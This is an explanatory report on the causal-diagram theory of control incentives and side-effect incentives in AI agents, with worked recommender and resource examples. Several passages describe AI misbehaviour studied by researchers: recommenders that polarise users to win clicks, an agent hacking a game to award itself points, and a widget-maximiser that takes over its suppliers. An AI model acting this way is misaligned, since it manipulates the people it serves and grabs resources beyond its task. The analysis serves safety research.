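# Side-effect incentives and control incentives in AI agents

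## What does it mean for an agent to have an incentive over a variable?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, which earn a score called the reward. Chess programs, autopilots and the software that fills a social media feed are all agents. Agents change many things that their designers did not include in the reward. An agent has a *control incentive* over one of these things if changing it is a means of earning more reward. It has a *side-effect incentive* if the action that earns the most reward also changes the thing, but the reward would have been just as high without that change.

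The distinction comes from AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Researchers worry that an agent might manipulate its users or resist correction because doing so helps it achieve its objective, and they want to know in advance which objectives create this incentive.

In this literature, an incentive is a feature of an agent's task, rather than a reason the agent feels, as in everyday speech. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as an altitude or a person's opinion. Saying that an agent has an incentive over a variable describes what the best available behaviour does to that variable, or gains through it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the examples of a chess player, human or machine, who often has an incentive to capture the opponent's queen, and a pilot or autopilot that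 has an incentive to move to a safe altitude. We can identify the autopilot's incentive without examining its inner workings if we know its goal and how altitude affects that goal, and assume that it is "smart enough" to do what helps.

### A recommender system and its diagram

The standard example is a recommender system. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes an algorithm that picks a series of posts for a user and earns reward when the user clicks. The designers want posts that suit each user's interests, not polarising content that makes the user click more predictably. But posts can change the user's opinions, and the reward depends only on clicks.

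To work out what such a reward encourages, Carey draws the situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with a node for each variable and arrows between nodes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues write in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that such a diagram specifies the agent's decisions and objectives, the causal relationships in its environment and the limits on its information.

In the recommender's diagram, the choice of posts is the decision node, conventionally drawn as a rectangle, and the clicks are the reward node, drawn as a diamond. (Many papers use "utility" instead of "reward"; here the two words mean the same thing.) The remaining variables are the user's original opinions and their influenced opinions, which they hold after seeing the posts. These get separate nodes because causes run forward in time and the arrows cannot form a cycle.

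An arrow runs from the posts to the influenced opinions because posts can persuade people. Another runs from the original opinions to the influenced opinions because people's later opinions depend partly on their earlier ones. There is also an arrow from the posts to the clicks because some posts are more clickable than others. If a user's current opinions affect what the user clicks on, there is a fourth arrow, from the influenced opinions to the clicks. Much of what follows depends on whether this fourth arrow is present.

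Arrows that point into a decision instead mark what the agent knows when it chooses. If the recommender has a record of the user's original opinions, an arrow goes from that record to the choice of posts.

A *directed path* is a chain of arrows followed from tail to head, and a variable's *descendants* are all the variables further along directed paths from it. The influenced opinions and the clicks are descendants of the posts. The original opinions are not, because the choice of posts cannot change what the user thought before seeing them. The choice may still reveal something about those opinions, though. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that information can travel along an arrow in both directions, while influence travels only forwards. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain, but hosing the ground does not make it rain.

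### Interventions and policies

The same asymmetry underlies the idea of an *intervention*, which means setting a variable by hand and letting the rest of the world react. Carey illustrates it with a sprinkler and a lawn. Healthy grass and a working sprinkler tend to go together, so a passer-by who sees healthy grass can reasonably guess that the sprinkler works. A gardener who transplants healthy grass onto the lawn can't infer this, and transplanting the grass doesn't repair the sprinkler. Turning the sprinkler on, however, does improve the grass. In the diagram, an intervention erases the arrows into the chosen variable, fixes its value, and lets the change affect its descendants.

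For the recommender, suppose someone could intervene to hold the user's influenced opinions at what they would have been if the user had seen only bland posts, while the recommender kept showing the posts it actually shows. Would the number of clicks change? No company can run that experiment, so the answer may be hard to measure, but a complete causal model determines it. The formal definition of a control incentive builds on a question of this type.

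The diagram doesn't specify which posts the recommender picks. That is set by a *policy*, a rule that turns what the agent observes into a decision. A policy might show football to one user and politics to another, or show everyone the same posts. Once the policy is fixed, every variable is determined by its causes and chance, so we can calculate the average reward the policy earns, called its expected reward. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected reward.

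An agent may have several optimal policies. Suppose inflammatory posts and gardening posts earn a recommender the same number of clicks, and all other posts earn fewer. Then one optimal policy stirs up users and another doesn't. It would be odd to say that the reward pushes the recommender towards changing users' politics, since it can do equally well without changing them. The formal definitions therefore count an effect as an incentive only if it occurs under every optimal policy, so that the agent can't avoid it without giving up reward.

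### What the analysis predicts, and what it needs to know

This analysis assumes a perfect maximiser, which real systems are not. Everitt and colleagues describe incentives as some of the key forces on an agent's behaviour, alongside the limits of its computing power, the choice of learning algorithm and its interface with the environment. A half-trained recommender, for example, may never discover that angry users are easy to predict. The analysis therefore describes where behaviour is heading as a system gets better at earning its reward, and it becomes more informative as systems become more capable. Carey adds that none of the concepts is specific to AI, but that they may fit AI systems more naturally than people, because AI systems are trained on explicit objectives and people only loosely resemble maximisers.

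The analysis requires less knowledge of the agent's internals but more knowledge of its environment, because the same goal calls for different means in different environments. Carey and colleagues note, for example, that a safe altitude for an aeroplane is not a safe altitude for a helicopter. This knowledge has to be causal, because the same correlation can be consistent with different incentives. Suppose that a company's logs show users with extreme opinions clicking more often than other users. If extreme opinions cause people to click, a recommender can earn reward by making its users more extreme. But the logs could look identical if having a lot of spare time makes people both click more and drift towards extreme opinions, in which case making a busy person more extreme would earn the recommender nothing.

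Everitt and colleagues make the stronger claim, in their summaries of the field, that inferring incentives without a causal model is impossible. They rely on a result from *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), which studies people who adapt their behaviour to an automated classifier, as loan applicants might adapt to a credit score. The paper proves that designing a classifier that gives people a reason to improve, rather than to game the score, is as hard as discovering the causal structure that connects the variables. A later survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), restates this result by saying that the two problems are equivalent.

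This is a strong result, but it concerns the incentives a designer creates for people, not those of an AI agent. Everitt and colleagues leave to future work the question of which other types of incentive strictly require a causal model. The logs example shows that correlations can leave an agent's incentives undetermined, but a general theorem covering every type of incentive would require further work.

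One can often draw the arrows in a causal diagram without knowing how strong any of the effects are, and Carey regards this as the ideal case for the method. Designers tend to be in this position because many of the arrows follow from choices they made when they built the agent and wrote its objective. The people who built the recommender, for example, know that clicks generate the reward, and they can draw the diagram without knowing how many political videos it takes to change a voter's views.

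The method is less useful when nobody knows the causal structure, because then nobody can draw the diagram, or when experimental data are abundant, because it may be simpler to measure the harmful behaviour directly. A single diagram also can't represent some situations, for instance when an early event determines which later variables exist. If a correct diagram lacks the necessary arrows, the incentive is absent. If the arrows are present, the incentive is possible, but the arrows alone don't determine whether it exists or how strong it is.

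### Two ways to change a user's mind

With these tools the two cases from the beginning can be put more carefully.

In one case, a recommender changes users' opinions because the change brings clicks. Carey suggests that it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so a recommender can raise its click rate by first showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The recommender then earns its reward through the user's altered state of mind, and a directed path leads from the posts to the opinions and on to the clicks. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation by Evans and co-authors with a similar result. A program trained by Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward, came to polarise its simulated users with its early recommendations, which made its later recommendations, catering to the polarisation, succeed more consistently. The result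 depends on how the users were simulated, and real users may be less pliable, but the program did find the indirect route to reward without being told to look for one.

In the other case, the posts that bring clicks also happen to change the user's opinions. Carey's example is a user who already prefers to click on persuasive videos. The recommender shows the videos because they get clicks today. The user's opinions drift as a result, but the drift contributes nothing to the reward. In the diagram, the posts have separate arrows to the clicks and to the opinions, and no arrow runs from the opinions to the clicks.

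An observer who watched only the feed and the user might be unable to tell these cases apart, because the posts and the user's change of mind could be the same in both. The imaginary intervention separates them by holding the user's opinions where bland posts would have left them while the recommender still shows the actual posts. Its clicks fall if it was earning them by changing the user's opinions, and stay the same if that change was a by-product.

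### A note on terms

The vocabulary is less tidy than the distinction, and older papers use some of the words differently.

Below, *control incentive* is short for what *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls an "instrumental control incentive". An agent has one over a variable if it can influence its reward through that variable. The earlier name was just "control incentive", and Everitt and colleagues say they added "instrumental" to stress that they meant control as a means to a goal rather than control that arises as a side effect.

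*Value of control*, an older idea from decision analysis, is what an agent would gain if it could set a variable at will, whether or not it can influence that variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out that a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation. Since the program usually cannot cause the resignation, knowing this is little help in predicting how it will play. A control incentive is narrower in that it requires both that the change affects the reward and that the agent's decision can produce it.

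"Side-effect incentive" has no settled definition. The nearest formal concept is Carey's *impact incentive*, which is present when every optimal policy moves a variable away from the value it would have under some baseline policy, such as showing only inert posts. An impact incentive can exist whether or not moving the variable earns any reward, so the concept covers both recommender cases. Here, a side-effect incentive means an impact incentive on a variable over which the agent has no control incentive.

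"Side effect" on its own has a looser meaning in AI safety. The talk *Epistemic Side Effects*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes negative side effects as undesirable changes to the world that the explicit objective allows, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. This definition requires the change to be bad, whether or not it helps the robot. In this report, a change is a side effect only if it isn't a means to the agent's objective. If the robot arrives sooner because it knocked the vase out of its path, moving the vase was a means. A side effect in this sense can be harmless or even welcome, as when a user discovers gardening in the feed and takes it up.

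### Does the difference matter for safety?

There is reason to hope that side-effect incentives are milder than control incentives. A recommender that benefits from changing users' opinions gains by getting better at it, whereas one that changes them only as a side effect gains nothing from extra persuasion and loses nothing if users resist. Much of the work on control incentives starts from a similar worry about agents that gain from such influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar et al., 2022) describes "delicate" parts of the world, which an agent should not use as a means to an end, and proposes a way to train agents that have no incentive to control them.

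But a user whose opinions have shifted may not much care which diagram was right. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman criticised the reliance on control incentives in their post *Counterfactual control incentives*. Researchers who had worked on the concept agreed with them on one point, that an agent may still influence a variable as a side effect when it has no control incentive over it. A recommender that gets no reward for radicalising its users also gets none for sparing them, so it may be no less dangerous than one that is rewarded for radicalising them.

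## How do control incentives and side-effect incentives differ formally?

Given a complete causal model of a recommender system, one can calculate whether the system changes its users' opinions as a means to an end or as a by-product. The calculation needs exact definitions. The first attempt, in 2019, counted too many things as incentives. A narrower definition followed in 2020, and a concept that includes side effects followed in 2024.

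### What would an agent like to control?

The first attempt started from the value of control. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, defined an *intervention incentive* as follows. Imagine that someone attaches a dial to a variable and hands the dial to the agent. If the agent can earn more expected reward with the dial than without it, it has an intervention incentive on that variable. Write V(π) for the expected reward of a policy π, and V(π, c) for its expected reward when the dial is at setting c. The condition is then

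max V(π, c) > max V(π)

The agent chooses both the policy and the setting on the left, and only the policy on the right. The difference between the two sides is the value of control, so the agent has an intervention incentive when this value is positive.

The paper's running example is a program that recommends a daily calorie intake and earns reward for the user's fitness. It can't observe how much the user exercises, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. The program would benefit from controlling exercise, because exercise makes people fitter. It would also benefit from controlling the tracker's firmware, because a more accurate step count leads to better advice. But it would gain nothing from controlling an estimate of walking distance based solely on the step count, since it already has the step count. It would also gain nothing from controlling how dirty the user's gym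 clothes are. Exercise makes clothes dirty, but dirtying them in some other way wouldn't make the user fitter.

Control over the exercise or the firmware would be valuable, but the program can't influence either. It only recommends calories, and no arrow in the diagram leads from the recommendation to those variables. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if we take such a model literally, the agent can do nothing about them.

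The earlier definition also covers variables outside the agent's reach, which is useful because diagrams are approximations. For example, the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code, and an agent could in principle use this to award itself points without finishing the game. The obvious diagram would omit that route, but the value of control of the score would still be positive, a sign that the score needs protecting. The later definitions lose this warning but better describe what the agent will do in the environment as drawn.

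### The control incentive

As Carey and colleagues defined it in 2020, a control incentive requires that the agent's decision affects the variable and that the variable affects the reward.

Combining these takes an unusual kind of hypothetical, which the paper introduces with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Going online affects the students' test results directly, and also indirectly, by changing how many of them attend. Suppose the lecture stays offline. Let A be attendance, T the test results, and A_l the attendance there would have been with the lecture online. Then T_{A_l} is what the test results would have been if attendance had been A_l *while the lecture stayed offline*. As many students skip class as if the lecture were online, but those who skip can't watch it at home.

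This is a *nested counterfactual*, a hypothetical inside another hypothetical. One reads the subscripts from the inside out, first working out what attendance would have been under the other decision, then returning to the actual decision and setting attendance to that value. This isolates the part of the decision's effect that occurs through attendance, which statisticians call a natural indirect effect.

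The definition of a control incentive applies the same trick to an agent's reward. Let D be the decision, W the variable of interest and U the reward. There is a control incentive on W if, for every optimal policy π, there is some situation o that can arise and some alternative decision d such that

E_π[U_{W_d} | o] ≠ E_π[U | o]

The right side is the average reward the policy earns in situation o, where o is everything the agent observes before deciding. The left side is the average reward the same policy would earn in the same situation if W alone took the value it would have had under d. In the thought experiment that holds a user's opinions where bland posts would have left them, W is the influenced opinions and d is the bland posts.

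The chess program's preference for its opponent to resign does not meet this condition. No available move makes the opponent resign, so W_d equals W for every move, and replacing one with the other has no effect.

A year later, *Agent Incentives* kept the definition under its longer name, "instrumental control incentive", and again called the older notion "value of control". Instrumental control incentives excluded side effects by design, and side effects still had no formal name.

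### The impact incentive

The name came in 2024, in the doctoral thesis that also supplied the recommender example. Pick a baseline policy b, such as showing only inert posts. There is an impact incentive on W, relative to b, if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W_π, W_b)] > c

Here W_π and W_b are the values that W takes under the two policies, δ measures the distance between them, and c is a positive threshold. The condition means that every optimal policy leaves W more than c away from where the baseline would have left it.

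The reward doesn't appear in this formula. It matters only because it determines which policies are optimal.

The comparison holds randomness fixed. Causal models of this type put all randomness into background factors, such as a user's mood that day, and these factors and the policy determine everything else. So W_π and W_b describe the same user in the same mood under two different feeds. A user who would have become an extremist under either feed doesn't count towards the recommender's impact.

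To test for a side-effect incentive, the analyst has to choose b, δ and c, and the result can depend on all three. Testing for a control incentive doesn't require these choices, since any available decision can serve as the alternative d.

The printed definition restricts W to variables that are *not* descendants of the decision, which is probably a slip. A decision can only change its descendants, so no variable could meet the definition as written, and the accompanying theorem requires W to be a descendant. The definition makes sense without the restriction. The printed formula also requires the inequality only "for some" setting of the background factors, which is odd because it takes an average over them. In the examples below, nothing is random under a given policy unless stated, so both readings give the same results.

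### Two recommenders

In a hypothetical example, a recommender can show either calm posts or outrage posts. Calm posts have a direct click rate of 0.10 and leave the user's polarisation at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Outrage posts have a direct click rate of 0.12 and leave polarisation at 0.7.

In model A, clicks depend on the posts alone. In model B, the click rate is the direct rate plus 0.1 times polarisation. The reward is the click rate in both models.

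| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation after calm posts | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Polarisation after outrage posts | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Click rate after calm posts | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Click rate after outrage posts | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Click rate after outrage posts, with polarisation reset to 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Both agents choose outrage, which raises polarisation by 0.5 over the calm baseline. With any threshold below 0.5, both have an impact incentive on polarisation.

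The last row separates them. It shows the nested counterfactual: the recommender still posts outrage, but the user's polarisation is what calm posts would have produced. Agent A loses nothing, so it has no control incentive, and its impact incentive is a side-effect incentive. Agent B drops from 0.19 to 0.14, so it has a control incentive. Of the 0.07 that B gains by choosing outrage over calm, 0.05 comes through polarisation and 0.02 comes directly from the posts. (B would choose outrage even without the 0.05, which complicates the question of whether it *intends* to polarise anyone.)

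The value of control is how much an agent could gain, beyond what it already gets, by setting a variable directly. Direct control of polarisation is worth nothing to agent A. Agent B would set polarisation to 1, which raises the click rate to 0.22, a gain of 0.03. This is less than the 0.05 that B would lose from a reset, which is how much B already gets through polarisation.

In a particular model, an agent can have a control incentive on a variable whose value of control is zero, so a control incentive is not simply value of control with an extra condition. Suppose that 0.7 is as polarised as anyone can be. Agent B's outrage posts then already push the user to the maximum, so the dial is worthless to B, but a reset to 0.2 still lowers B's utility by 0.05.

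### Two oddities in the control incentive

The definition of a control incentive uses ≠ rather than <, so a reset that *raises* the reward also counts. Suppose that polarisation puts users off, so that the click rate is the direct rate minus 0.02 times polarisation. Outrage posts get a click rate of 0.106 and calm posts get 0.096, so the recommender still chooses outrage. Resetting polarisation to 0.2 would raise the click rate to 0.116.

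By the formal definition, this recommender has a control incentive on polarisation, even though polarising its users is a side effect that lowers its utility and not a means to anything. Carey and colleagues explain their condition as meaning that the agent can benefit from controlling the variable, or lose from being unable to. That fits this case, because the recommender would benefit from depolarising its users if it could do so without changing the posts. But reading "control incentive" as "the agent gains by making this change" gets the case backwards. Whoever runs the calculation should check the sign of the difference as well as whether there is one.

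The definitions also give an odd result when two variables can stand in for each other. Suppose that outrage posts make a user both angry and afraid, that calm posts do neither, and that the user clicks if angry or afraid. Resetting only one of these emotions doesn't stop the clicks, because the other is enough to cause them. Neither emotion alone therefore has a control incentive on it, and since the posts change both, each looks like a side effect, even though the recommender gets all its clicks by upsetting people.

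The definitions from 2020 and 2021 concern one variable at a time, so they don't cover this case. The 2024 version allows W to be a set of variables, and resetting anger and fear together does eliminate the clicks, so the recommender has a control incentive on the pair. It therefore helps to check whether a change belongs to a group of changes that jointly produce the reward before calling it a side effect.

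### Reading incentives off a diagram

All these calculations used numbers designers rarely have. The definitions are useful in practice largely because each has a test that requires only the diagram.

- A diagram with one decision *admits* a control incentive on W if and only if some directed path runs from the decision to W and on to a reward.
- It admits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and some reward are both downstream of the decision.

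A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one set of numbers and rules that fits the diagram produces that incentive. Each test has two halves, and their short proofs follow.

For the control incentive, suppose first that the diagram has no path from the decision through W to a reward. Then either the decision isn't upstream of W, or W isn't upstream of any reward. In the first case, W would have been the same under any other decision, so resetting it to W_d doesn't change it. In the second case, the reset may change W, but this doesn't affect any reward. In both cases U_{W_d} equals U for every user and every mood, so the averages are equal and there is no control incentive.

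If such a path exists, one example is enough to show that a control incentive is possible. Suppose the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is set to 0. The reward at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which earns 1. If W is reset to the value it would have had under a decision of 0, that 0 is copied down the rest of the path and the reward falls to 0.

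The proof for the impact incentive has the same structure. If W isn't downstream of the decision, no policy can change it, so its distance from the baseline is always zero. If no reward is downstream of the decision, every policy earns the same reward, so the baseline policy is itself optimal, and its distance from itself is zero. In the other direction, suppose that one path leads from the decision to W and another to a reward. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and copy it along both paths. The only optimal choice is 1, which makes W equal 1, whereas a baseline policy of choosing 0 makes W equal 0.

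Value of control also has a test, given in the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues. The first step is to delete the arrows that bring the agent information it has no use for, such as the walking-distance estimate. The diagram admits a positive value of control on a variable if and only if the remaining arrows form a directed path from that variable to a reward. The path doesn't have to start at the decision, which is why the tracker's firmware passes the test.

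For the recommender, the test for control incentives depends on whether an arrow runs from influenced opinions to clicks, as it does in model B but not in model A. A designer who is sure the arrow is absent can rule out a control incentive without knowing any click rates, but can't rule out an impact incentive, because opinions and clicks are both still downstream of the posts.

### Does every control incentive come with an impact incentive?

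The thesis that defines the impact incentive describes it as broader than the control incentive, covering every variable with a control incentive as well as predictable side effects. This is true for the diagrams, because if a path runs from the decision through W to a reward, then W and the reward are both downstream of the decision. Any diagram that passes the control test therefore also passes the impact test.

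It can be wrong for a particular model. The following counterexample is not from the published work, but it is easy to check. An assistant program books one of two equally good rooms for a meeting, and the calendar invitation copies the booking. The program earns 1 if the invitation lists the room it booked, and 0 otherwise. In symbols, the booking D is 0 or 1, the invitation W copies D, and the reward U is 1 when W equals D and 0 otherwise.

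The invitation always copies the booking, so every policy earns 1 and is optimal. If the program books room 0 but the invitation is reset to what it would have been had the program booked room 1, people go to the wrong room and the reward falls from 1 to 0. The same happens with the rooms swapped. If the program chooses by tossing a coin, a reset halves its average reward. So there is a control incentive on the invitation under every optimal policy.

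But there is no impact incentive, whatever the baseline. Any baseline policy is optimal, so at least one optimal policy leaves the invitation as it would be under the baseline. The reward requires the invitation to match the booking but doesn't favour either room.

The same failure occurs in model B, which is a more ordinary case than an agent that earns the same reward whatever it does. Suppose the company already shows outrage posts, and its engineers take the existing feed as the baseline. The optimal policy leaves polarisation at 0.7, so there is no impact incentive relative to that baseline. The control incentive is unchanged, because resetting polarisation to the level that *calm* posts would have produced still lowers the agent's reward by 0.05.

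Side-effect incentives are still the impact incentives that are not control incentives. But an engineer who finds no impact incentive on a variable can't conclude that there is no control incentive on it, unless the diagram separately rules one out. Because impact incentives are defined relative to a baseline, side-effect incentives are too. For example, Agent A has a side-effect incentive relative to a baseline of calm posts, but not relative to its own existing feed.

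### What a diagram cannot settle

The tests can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists, because a path can be present without the incentive. Suppose the recommender in model B earns a bonus if the click rate reaches 0.13, instead of a reward for each click. Polarisation still increases clicks, and clicks determine the bonus, so the path from posts through polarisation to the reward remains. Calm posts reach only 0.12, so the recommender must show outrage posts to earn the bonus. But these posts would still reach 0.14 if we reset polarisation to its calm value, so the recommender has only a side-effect incentive on polarisation, not a control incentive. With a target of 0.15, the diagram is the same, but the recommender has a control incentive because outrage posts can't reach the target without the extra polarisation.

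In a proposal for safer question-answering systems, Everitt and colleagues describe a less artificial case, a system that earns reward when its predictions come true. If people trust the system, its prediction that a company will go bankrupt may scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy. This creates a path from the decision (the prediction) through a variable (the bankruptcy) to the reward.

Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy, the *counterfactual oracle*, uses a coin toss to decide whether people read the system's answer. On heads, they read it, and the system's reward is 0 whatever happens, so it gains nothing by using its answer to affect the world. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later sets the reward by comparing the answer with what actually happened. The value of control is then positive, because the system would gain from changing the outcome, but it has no means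 of doing so.

Everitt and colleagues draw a separate diagram for each outcome of the coin flip, and neither contains a path from the answer through the world to the reward. A single diagram for both outcomes would contain that path, because the answer sometimes affects the world and the world sometimes affects the reward. The path test then couldn't rule out a control incentive, even though there isn't one. Ruling it out would require doing the calculation or knowing enough to split the diagram in two.

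The combined case also shows that side-effect incentives can be what a designer wants. If the system has to answer before it knows how the coin will land, it does best to give the answer that would be most accurate when nobody reads it. On heads, people read that answer and act on it, so events unfold differently than if the system had stayed silent. The system has an incentive to give an answer that changes the world, but no incentive to change the world in order to be right, which is roughly what one hopes for from a good forecaster.

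The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, a limitation that *Agent Incentives* acknowledges. If the effect of polarisation on clicks in model B were 0.001 instead of 0.1, a reset would reduce the recommender's expected reward by 0.0005 instead of 0.05. The arrows would be the same, and the control incentive would still exist by the formal definition, since any difference in expected reward is enough. But a designer would be right to ignore it, at least compared with the original. To find out which case applies, the designer has to measure how much polarisation affects clicks.

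It would help to know how often an incentive exists when the diagram admits it. If two variables are connected in the relevant way in a causal graph, they are statistically dependent in almost every model that fits the graph. Nobody had proved a similar theorem for incentives when the impact incentive was introduced. Such a theorem might be less useful than it sounds, because almost every model could have the incentive while in many of them it was tiny. In the bonus example, a little randomness in whether the company pays the bonus would be enough to create a tiny control incentive where there had been none.

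The diagram must also show the right agent. The same learning system can be described with different decision and reward nodes, and that choice can determine whether an effect counts as control or as a side effect.

### Agents that decide more than once

Everything so far assumed a single decision. A real recommender chooses one post after another, and whether it has an incentive when choosing one post can depend on how it chooses the others.

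Suppose an agent enters two digits into a combination lock whose code is 9, 9. If it enters 9 first, it has a control incentive on the second digit displayed, because that digit determines whether the lock opens. If it enters 8 first, it has no such incentive, because the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is. So whether the agent has a control incentive at its second decision depends on how it makes the first.

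When an agent makes several decisions, an incentive can be defined more or less strictly. The strictest definition requires the incentive to exist however the agent makes its other decisions. A weaker one requires it only when the agent makes them optimally, under either every optimal policy or at least one. The most permissive requires it under at least one policy, optimal or not. In the lock example, the incentive exists under every optimal policy, because opening the lock requires a first 9, but it doesn't exist under every policy.

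The diagram test extends to all these versions only as a way to rule incentives out. The test treats every decision except the one of interest as an ordinary variable that follows some fixed rule. If the resulting diagram doesn't admit a given control or impact incentive, the agent doesn't have that incentive at that decision in any of the versions, however it behaves at its other decisions.

The extension makes the test harder for a recommender to pass. Suppose a user's opinions have no direct effect on clicks, but the recommender observes those opinions before choosing the next post. When we analyse its first choice, we treat the next choice as an ordinary variable. A path now runs from the first post through the user's opinions and the next post to the clicks, so the designer can no longer rule out a control incentive on the opinions from the diagram alone.

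## Why would an agent change something its reward does not depend on?

An agent has no direct reason to change a variable that its reward does not depend on, but agents often change such variables anyway. Sometimes the best action changes the variable as a side effect, or the variable uses up something the agent needs. In other cases, the agent is indifferent to the variable and changes it by chance, or training has given the agent a goal that differs from its reward.

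### One action, two effects

In the simplest case, a decision affects both the reward and something else that the reward does not depend on. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. They expect that the robot will probably knock over a vase of water in its path.

If the vase blocks the robot's path, clearing it away is a means to the robot's goal. If the vase is instead on a shaky shelf beside the path, the robot can cross at full speed in 10 seconds, but the vibration topples the vase. At a gentler speed, it crosses in 10.1 seconds and the vase survives. If the reward depends only on crossing time, full speed is the only optimal policy, so the robot has a side-effect incentive on the vase. It has no control incentive, because gluing the vase to the shelf wouldn't change the crossing time.

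Saving a tenth of a second is enough to produce this result. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task, because an objective that covers one aspect of the environment can amount to indifference about the rest. The harm can therefore be out of all proportion to the gain, since full speed would be optimal whether the vase was worth five pounds or five million.

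This robot has an incentive to go fast. Calling it motivated to break vases would be misleading, because it would gain nothing by turning back to break a vase that happened to survive.

The unrewarded effect can also be a change in a person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant is rewarded according to Derek's initial preferences, so its best policy is to encourage him. Derek becomes a poet and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because its reward still depends on his initial preferences.

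Carroll and colleagues describe an incentive to influence someone's preferences, which is close to an impact incentive with inaction as the baseline. Derek's assistant has this incentive even though its reward ignores his later preferences. It also has a control incentive if Derek had to change his preferences to become a poet, because the change would then be a means. If he would write just as much without coming to hate it, the change is a by-product.

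A consequence can also have no effect on the reward because it arrives too late. In another of their examples, a recommender can show clickbait, which gets a better response today but leaves users disillusioned. If the recommender maximises only today's reward, the loss of trust is a side effect. If it maximises reward over a longer period, trust affects the reward, and clickbait is no longer optimal. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

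A longer horizon removes a reason for the system to neglect users' trust, but it can also create control incentives by giving the system a reason to change users' minds. In one example, the system loses 100 points at the first step by turning a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, then earns 100 at each later step because Bob now likes what he sees. The result is a net gain from the third step onwards.

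Some side effects are welcome, but Amodei and colleagues expect them to be harmful on average, because the world may already reflect what people want, and disturbing it tends to move it away from that.

### Competition for a limited resource

A robot's fastest route may or may not endanger a vase, depending on how the furniture is arranged. Damage is much more predictable when the things an agent's reward depends on and the things it doesn't depend on need the same limited resource.

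Suppose a program divides 10 units of water between a field, which gets x1, and a wetland, which gets x2, so that x1 + x2 = 10. The reward is x1. The best split is 10 and 0, because each unit left in the wetland reduces the reward by 1. Compared with a baseline of 5 and 5, every optimal policy lowers x2 by 5.

There is no control incentive on the wetland, because the reward would still be 10 if someone restored the wetland to 5 units while the field kept its 10. (This would take 15 units of water, but an intervention in a causal model doesn't have to stay within the budget.) The diagram has the same two branches as the vase example. Here the budget also determines the direction of the side effect, because more water for the field means less for the wetland, down to zero.

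Suppose the program can open a sluice that raises the water supply from 10 units to 12. The best policy opens the sluice and sends all the water to the field. If the supply were reset to 10 and the field still received all of it, the reward would fall from 12 to 10, so the program has a control incentive on the supply, though still none on the wetland. If the supply is fixed at 10, extra water would still be valuable, but the program has no control incentive on the supply.

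The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system optimising a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

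The word "often" matters because leaving a variable out of the objective doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to change it. In the water example, the reason comes from the shared budget and a reward that always favours more. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, questions whether Russell's remark applies to modest goals. In its example, taking over the world becomes attractive to an AI that maximises widget production without limit. If the AI's target is 15 widgets, and efficient ordinary methods produce 15, it seems to have much less reason to disturb anything.

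The post then shows how the problem can return. Let v be the number of widgets, and let the reward be −(v − 15)². The expected reward is

E[−(v − 15)²] = −Var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

The AI can make the last term zero by using ordinary methods to produce 15 widgets on average. But breakdowns and late deliveries make production vary, and the variance term lowers the expected reward. If the standard deviation is 2 widgets, the expected reward is −4. If the AI could reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 by building spare factories and taking over its suppliers, the expected reward would rise to −0.01. The suppliers would then be a means of earning reward, so the AI would have a control incentive on them. As a side effect, the suppliers' other customers would no longer be able to buy parts.

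So a modest target doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. Whether the AI would go to such lengths depends on what options it has and what it would give up by taking them. If the reward were the same for anything between 10 and 20 widgets, the AI would have much less to gain from taking over a supplier.

#### When does the competition do harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result close to Russell's remark. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world, and their utility rises with each one. A state s is possible if C(s) ≤ 0. The constraint function C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes cannot all increase without limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designers give a robot a reward, called the proxy utility, that rises with each of only J attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the rest. The robot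 keeps increasing the proxy utility until it approaches its highest possible value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy utility, so the process hadn't finished.

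Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this isn't surprising and may not even be a bad outcome. In the water example, someone who values a unit of water equally in either place gets a utility of 10 from any split, so they lose nothing if the wetland is drained. But if each use has diminishing returns, so that utility is √x1 + √x2, an even split gives about 4.5, while sending everything to the field gives about 3.2.

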